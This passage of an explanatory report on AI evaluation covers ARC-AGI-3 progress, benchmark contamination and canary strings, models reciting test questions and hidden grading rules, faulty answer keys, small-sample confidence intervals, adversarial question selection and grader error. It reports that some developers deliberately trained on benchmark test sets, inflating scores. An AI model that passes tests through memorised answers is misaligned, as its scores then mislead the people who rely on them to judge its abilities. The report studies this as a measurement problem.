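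Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35%. The gain is slightly inflated because the researchers reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, but the reruns alone are unlikely to explain a gain this large.

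Leading models now saturate ARC-AGI-3 when they can use an adapter. Its games are also predictable, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many real situations. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can invent new ideas.

### Which failures have lasted?

Leading models have improved most at discovering the rules of small, predictable games, going from almost complete failure to human-level efficiency between March and September 2026. Their ability to improve through practice has grown more slowly, but practice now produces a gain of two to five objectives in Earthborne Rangers, whereas in July it made no measurable difference.

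Reasoning models also failed less often at following an interface's instructions. In LLM Chess, such failures lost them about a quarter of their games, compared with nearly three-quarters for other models, and lost o3 none. But reasoning models also produced the high rate of formatting errors in CL-bench, so the problem remained in early 2026. Choosing from three actions may be easier than remembering several formatting rules from a long document.

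Models' trouble keeping track of information has lasted longer. GPT-6.2 Astra still scores about 30 percentage points lower in ARC Prize's standard harness than with an adapter, and Gemini 4 Argon scores about 48 points lower. This weakness matters less in products that preserve the model's reasoning, but it can appear when a company builds its own software around a model.

It is harder to tell whether models have become better at learning from long documents. CL-bench tested ten models from a short period, and the newer of OpenAI's two GPT-5 models did worse than the older one. Running the same tasks on models from late 2026 would show whether they still misapply what they read.

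These newer tests also don't show whether old habits interfere with new rules, which is what base-9 arithmetic was meant to test. ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers use unfamiliar games, so a model has few old habits to overcome. LLM Chess keeps the ordinary rules, and CL-bench alters facts but has no matching tasks with the original ones. BIG-bench's modified arithmetic and OpenAI's altered chess could test this better if researchers ran them on current models alongside the ordinary versions.

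## When can a score on a contributed task be trusted?

A wrong answer key, a faulty grader or an awkward prompt can lower a model's score on a contributed task, and exposure to the answers in training can raise it.

### Contamination and canary strings

Contamination means a model's training data includes test questions or answers. Developers train language models on text from the internet, where BIG-bench and OpenAI Evals publish their questions. A model trained on a question and its answer can repeat the answer without working it out, so its score partly measures memory.

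BIG-bench's organisers tried to prevent this with a canary string, a long random code that would appear only in BIG-bench's files and in discussions of it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that developers could search their training data for the string and leave out any document that contained it. Other benchmarks later included BIG-bench's string in their own, so that developers who filtered only for BIG-bench would exclude those benchmarks too.

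The string can also help detect contamination, as *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* points out. The code is too long to guess, so a model that reproduces it must have trained on at least one document that contained it.

The precaution didn't keep BIG-bench out of GPT-4's training data. In a footnote to its 2023 report on the model, OpenAI disclosed that it had inadvertently mixed in portions of the benchmark, so it excluded BIG-bench from the published results. According to jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to chat, could recall large portions of the code for four of 19 tasks tested, including simple arithmetic. The other 15 may have been in the training data too, since models don't memorise everything they are trained on.

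*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as later models that can also reproduce the string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes from this that Google probably trained Gemini 3 Pro on a broad set of benchmark data.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* notes that the string also appears in other posts, so a model could have learned it from an article about canary strings. Google also filters by looking for the text of benchmark questions rather than for canary strings. In a reply to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that this method is stronger because it catches copies of a question that lack the string. The post's author counters that Google can miss benchmarks it didn't think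 to look for. They both favour using the two methods together, which would catch more than either alone.

Recalling a task's code is therefore much better evidence of contamination than recalling the string.

### How much of a test can a model recite?

In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues tested directly whether models could recall benchmark questions, in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They gave four public base models a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let the models keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out the next questions in the test set, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer, apart from differences in capitals and spacing.

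| Base model | HumanEval (programming) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | BIG-bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 2.0% |

ERNIE even reproduced a typing error, "examble", from one of the HumanEval problems. The figures for BIG-bench Hard are much lower, but they don't prove that it is uncontaminated, because a model may have trained on a question and benefited without reciting it in this test. On the other hand, some of the matches could be coincidences, because a model could write a short question, such as whether "not True or False" is true, by chance.

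Leaked questions can greatly change scores. *Gaperon* (2025) describes models whose developers deliberately trained them on benchmark test sets, which substantially affected their performance. Qin and colleagues propose an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every leaked question wrong. By this measure, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models.

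The Anti-Hack score is deliberately harsh, since a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. Suppose 40 of a test's 100 questions leaked, and a model gets 90 right, including all 40 leaked ones. Its Anti-Hack score is 50%, but it got 50 of the other 60 right, or 83%. If the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest, 83% is a better estimate of its ability.

Fresh questions are a simpler remedy. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) recounts that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems from before 2021 but none of a set of more recent ones. It had probably memorised the older problems, provided the recent ones weren't much harder. Fresh questions are easy to produce for BIG-bench tasks that a program generates, but someone has to write them for most other tasks.

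Contamination also affects newer crowd-sourced tests. In a Terminal-Bench task about harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, Qin and colleagues asked the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions. It listed four vocal ranges that the task's hidden tests check but the task's instructions never mention. The model could have guessed these ranges, since harmony textbooks give typical ones. But guessing probably doesn't explain every case, because the model stated hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks during normal work, while its predecessor did so on only one.

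### Why private questions aren't enough

Keeping questions private prevents only one kind of contamination, according to Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*. They distinguish five:

| What the model has access to | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The question or its answer | The test file is in the training data | Keeping the questions private |
| The source of the question | A private medical question comes from a published case report | Choosing sources carefully, and asking questions that combine several |
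| The outcome | A model "predicts" an event that its training data describes | Asking about events still unresolved when training ended |
| The pattern | A new word problem follows a very common template | Changing the names and numbers, then comparing scores |
| The answer, during the test | An agent finds the solution online | Blocking internet access and reading the agent's logs |

Whether prior knowledge counts as contamination depends on what the test is for. A model deserves a good score on an eval of literary knowledge if it can recall a great many Tang poems, but not if it has memorised the eval's answer key.

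Another difficulty is that a company usually has to see a test's questions to run them on its own model. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial of "double-blind" evaluation, in which outside organisations test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks inside a cryptographically protected environment. This is meant to keep anyone from using the questions to prepare later models. The method could work for a new private benchmark, but not for a registry whose questions anyone can download.

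### Using contributed evals for training

Some contamination is accidental, but contributors to OpenAI Evals agreed to let OpenAI reuse their questions. The form hbVLMedia received refers only to "future service improvements to our product", which covers very different uses. If OpenAI only studied the failures to find their cause, the eval would remain a fair test of the next model. If it trained a model on similar questions, a better score might not carry over to other kinds of question. If it trained on the eval itself, the score would mean very little. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a list of the evals it has used in these ways. The MIT licence also allows other developers to train on the questions.

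OpenAI disclosed that it deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of the GSM8K benchmark's training set. The benchmark's test questions are separate, so training on this set doesn't reveal their answers. A 15-question eval is too small to split into training and test sets. A contributor who wanted to know whether a later model had really improved would need to keep some similar questions private.

A popular guess is that one of OpenAI's models plays chess well because of a chess eval in OpenAI's repository. In September 2023, GrantSlatton (2023) reported that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a text instead of chatting, played chess at a rating of about 1800. GPT-4 had lost badly to a weak chess engine in GrantSlatton's earlier tests. Someone posted in the same thread that the chess eval had been added six months before, and that this was "probably" the reason.

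There is no proof of this. Nobody in the thread knew what chess data the model had trained on, and one eval seems too small to teach a model to play whole games well. OpenAI might have responded to the eval by adding more chess to the training data, but that is also speculation.

Ordinary training data is a good alternative explanation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper, states that GPT-4's training data included chess games, but only those with players rated 1800 or higher. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had similar data, it could have learned from those games. This wouldn't explain why GPT-4 played so much worse, but the chat format might. In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, Willison (2024) describes the blogger Dynomight's theory that models play much better when continuing a list of moves than when answering in a conversation. Carlini, who also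 tested the model, has "no idea" why it learned to play good moves.

### Wrong answers

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked questions from 15 popular benchmarks, including three BIG-bench tasks. They gave each question to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise faulty questions. They call the corrected sets "platinum benchmarks", on which a score of 100% should be possible.

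| BIG-bench task | Questions checked | Bad questions | Share of model errors due to bad questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 200 | 9 (4.5%) | 24% |
| Logical deduction | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Navigation | 200 | 0 | 0% |

These are good results compared with those for SVAMP, a set of school mathematics problems, where Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 30 of 300 questions and attributed about three-quarters of the models' errors to them. The researchers say the error rates are low because programs generated these tasks. A program doesn't miscount, though it can write an ambiguous question, such as how many vegetables are in a list that includes a tomato. The rest of BIG-bench may be less reliable, because people wrote many of the other tasks by hand and people make more kinds of mistakes.

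The figures are also lower bounds, because the researchers didn't read questions on which every model's answer matched the reference answer. If the models had all memorised a wrong reference answer, or had all answered an ambiguous question as its author intended, the researchers would have missed the flaw.

A few bad questions matter more as models improve. If a model fails half of the 200 counting questions, the nine bad ones can explain at most 9% of its failures. If it scores 94%, it fails only 12 questions, and the bad ones could explain three-quarters of its failures. Bad questions may therefore obscure real failures on a benchmark that seems saturated at 95%. On the platinum version of object counting, for example, OpenAI's o1-preview still got 15 of 191 questions wrong.

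Software can now do some of the checking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the tasks its system flagged raised average scores on all five benchmarks it examined this way, by about 13 percentage points on one. Removing any tasks that models often fail would raise the average, so the rise doesn't prove that the flagged tasks were faulty.

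Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* instead uses statistics to select suspicious questions for experts to review, with data on 21,905 questions from benchmarks including LegalBench. For instance, if weak models get a question right and strong ones get it wrong, the answer key may be wrong. This screening would be particularly useful for a crowd-sourced collection, but it needs results from many models, so it can't check a newly submitted eval.

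### Small samples

OpenAI could not reliably apply its 90% cutoff for GPT-4's score to a task with only 15 questions, the minimum it required. Suppose GPT-4 gets 13 of 15 right, or 87%. If the 15 are a random sample of all the questions the contributor could have asked, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's score on all of them is about 62% to 96%, so that score could be well below the cutoff or above it.

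This interval comes from Wilson's formula, where *p* is the observed score, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The more familiar method takes the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it gives 69% to 104%, but a score can't exceed 100%. If the model gets all 15 right, the familiar method gives 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty, while Wilson's gives 80% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the familiar method for large samples. In the paper's simulations, nominal 95% intervals from the familiar method contained the true score only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

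More questions narrow the interval, but slowly:

| Correct answers | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 15 | 87% | 62% to 96% |
| 130 of 150 | 87% | 80% to 91% |
| 1,300 of 1,500 | 87% | 85% to 88% |

If GPT-4 would get 80% of all such questions right, it had a 17% chance of scoring above the cutoff on a sample of 15, in which case OpenAI would have rejected an eval that tested a real weakness. If it would get 95% right, it had a 17% chance of falling short of the cutoff, in which case OpenAI would have accepted an eval of something GPT-4 did well. With 100 questions, the chances of these two errors fall to less than 1% and about 3%, respectively.

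The real uncertainty is often larger, because contributors don't choose questions at random. If an eval contains five versions of each of three puzzles, a model that solves one version of a puzzle will probably solve the other four. The fifteen questions then provide little more information than three would.

Luck also affects rankings. Suppose ten models would each get 80% of all possible questions right, and each takes a 100-question test. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 86%, and whichever model gets it will seem the best. Xu and Thomadsen (2026) call this the winner's curse in *SOTA or Luck?* and estimate that it inflated the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. A lead of one or two points on a small benchmark may therefore be due to luck.

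### Questions chosen because a model fails them

Keeping only the questions that one model gets wrong also distorts comparisons with other models. Suppose models A and B each get 80 of 100 questions right but fail different ones. If a contributor keeps only the 20 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 100%.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four existing datasets and repeatedly removed the questions that a chosen model answered easily, using 18 models in turn. On one dataset, which tests whether a model can judge how two sentences are related, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After the researchers removed the questions that a very strong model answered easily, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

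The filtering made the questions harder for every model, but especially for the one the researchers filtered against. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it was the one filtered against, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model the researchers used. The surviving questions were more often ones whose answers people had disagreed about, a problem similar to that of Humanity's Last Exam.

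Li (2026) explains in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that using several models to choose questions reduces the dependence on any one of them but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose four models vote, and a question stays only if fewer than half of them solve it. Model A's vote matters when exactly one of the others solves the question. If A solves it too, the question is removed, and if A fails, it stays, so A's vote can lower A's score but never raise it. Li found that this penalty persisted on a programming benchmark when the same models answered prompts in a different format.

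The choice of questions can also favour whole families of models. Li cites research in which models descended from Llama and Qwen were nearly tied. When the researchers sorted questions by two features that predicted which family would do better, either family could lead by six to 11 points on BIG-bench Hard and the MuSR benchmark. The penalty for models used to filter questions doesn't always change a ranking, though. Li found no clear reversal between the models that filtered MMLU-Pro's questions and unrelated models.

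A reasonable reply is that contributed evals are meant to find faults, not to rank models. An engineer who wants to fix GPT-4 needs examples of its failures, whether or not they are fair to the model. Phang and colleagues also still consider the method a viable way to make harder tests, as long as researchers test a wide range of models and don't use the filtering model to judge the questions' difficulty.

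However, selecting the questions a model fails can mislead even an engineer who only wants to track progress, because a model's answers often vary from run to run. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, and the engineer keeps the 50 or so that it fails. On a second run, the unchanged model will get about half of these right, so its score will rise from 0% to about 50%. To avoid crediting this rise to a new version, the engineer should rerun the old model on the chosen questions and compare the new version with that second score.

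Testing for a failure on new questions provides stronger evidence than the examples that first revealed it, because the new questions weren't selected for being ones the model got wrong. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes divided correctly, got a whole number, and then rounded it up. In one problem, it calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses but answered 738. The researchers generated more problems of the same kind and found that the model made this mistake 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number.

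### Mistakes by model graders

In a model-graded eval, the grader's mistakes change the scores in a predictable way if they are equally common for every model. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and mistakenly accepts 20% of incorrect ones. Then:

reported score = 0.95 × true score + 0.20 × (1 − true score)

A model that is right 80% of the time scores 80%, because the two kinds of grading mistake cancel out. A model that is right 40% of the time scores 50%, which shrinks the measured gap between the two models from 40 percentage points to 30.

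Somebody who knows both rates can recover the true score by subtracting 0.20 from the reported score and dividing by 0.75. For the weaker model, this gives (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.40, or 40%. A meta-eval that reports only one agreement figure doesn't supply these two rates.

The correction fails if the grader's error rates differ between models, for example if it accepts more wrong answers from a model that writes confidently. The author would then need people to check a sample of answers from each model. Giving the grader a narrower question also helps. Vendrow and colleagues used a model to decide whether short answers such as "five" and "5" were equivalent, which leaves much less room for error than deciding whether a joke is funny.

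### Sensitivity to wording

A model can get a question wrong because of its phrasing, even when it can work out the answer. Vendrow and colleagues found that when they asked which of two events in a passage happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small chose the first event more than 85% of the time. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro worked out the order correctly and then gave the wrong event as its answer. Other models did not have this problem with the wording.

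These models are older, but the problem for contributors is general. Somebody who wrote 15 history questions in this form would probably conclude that Gemini 1.5 Pro couldn't put events in order. They could test this by rewording the questions, for example as "Which event came later?" If the score rises sharply, the model had trouble with the original phrase, not with understanding the passage.

In another example, Willison reports that Dynomight got GPT-4o to play much better chess through prompting alone. An eval with a single chess prompt could therefore seriously underestimate how well a model can play.

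Researchers can reduce this problem by trying several prompts and reporting the range of scores. They should also state how much effort they put into getting good answers, including the number of attempts allowed. Angulo and colleagues found this information in only 13% of the documents they examined.

Reporting only the best prompt's score would bring back the winner's curse, since the best of ten prompts will have scored well partly by luck. A fairer method is to choose the prompt using separate practice questions, with the same number of tries for each model, and then use it on the real test.
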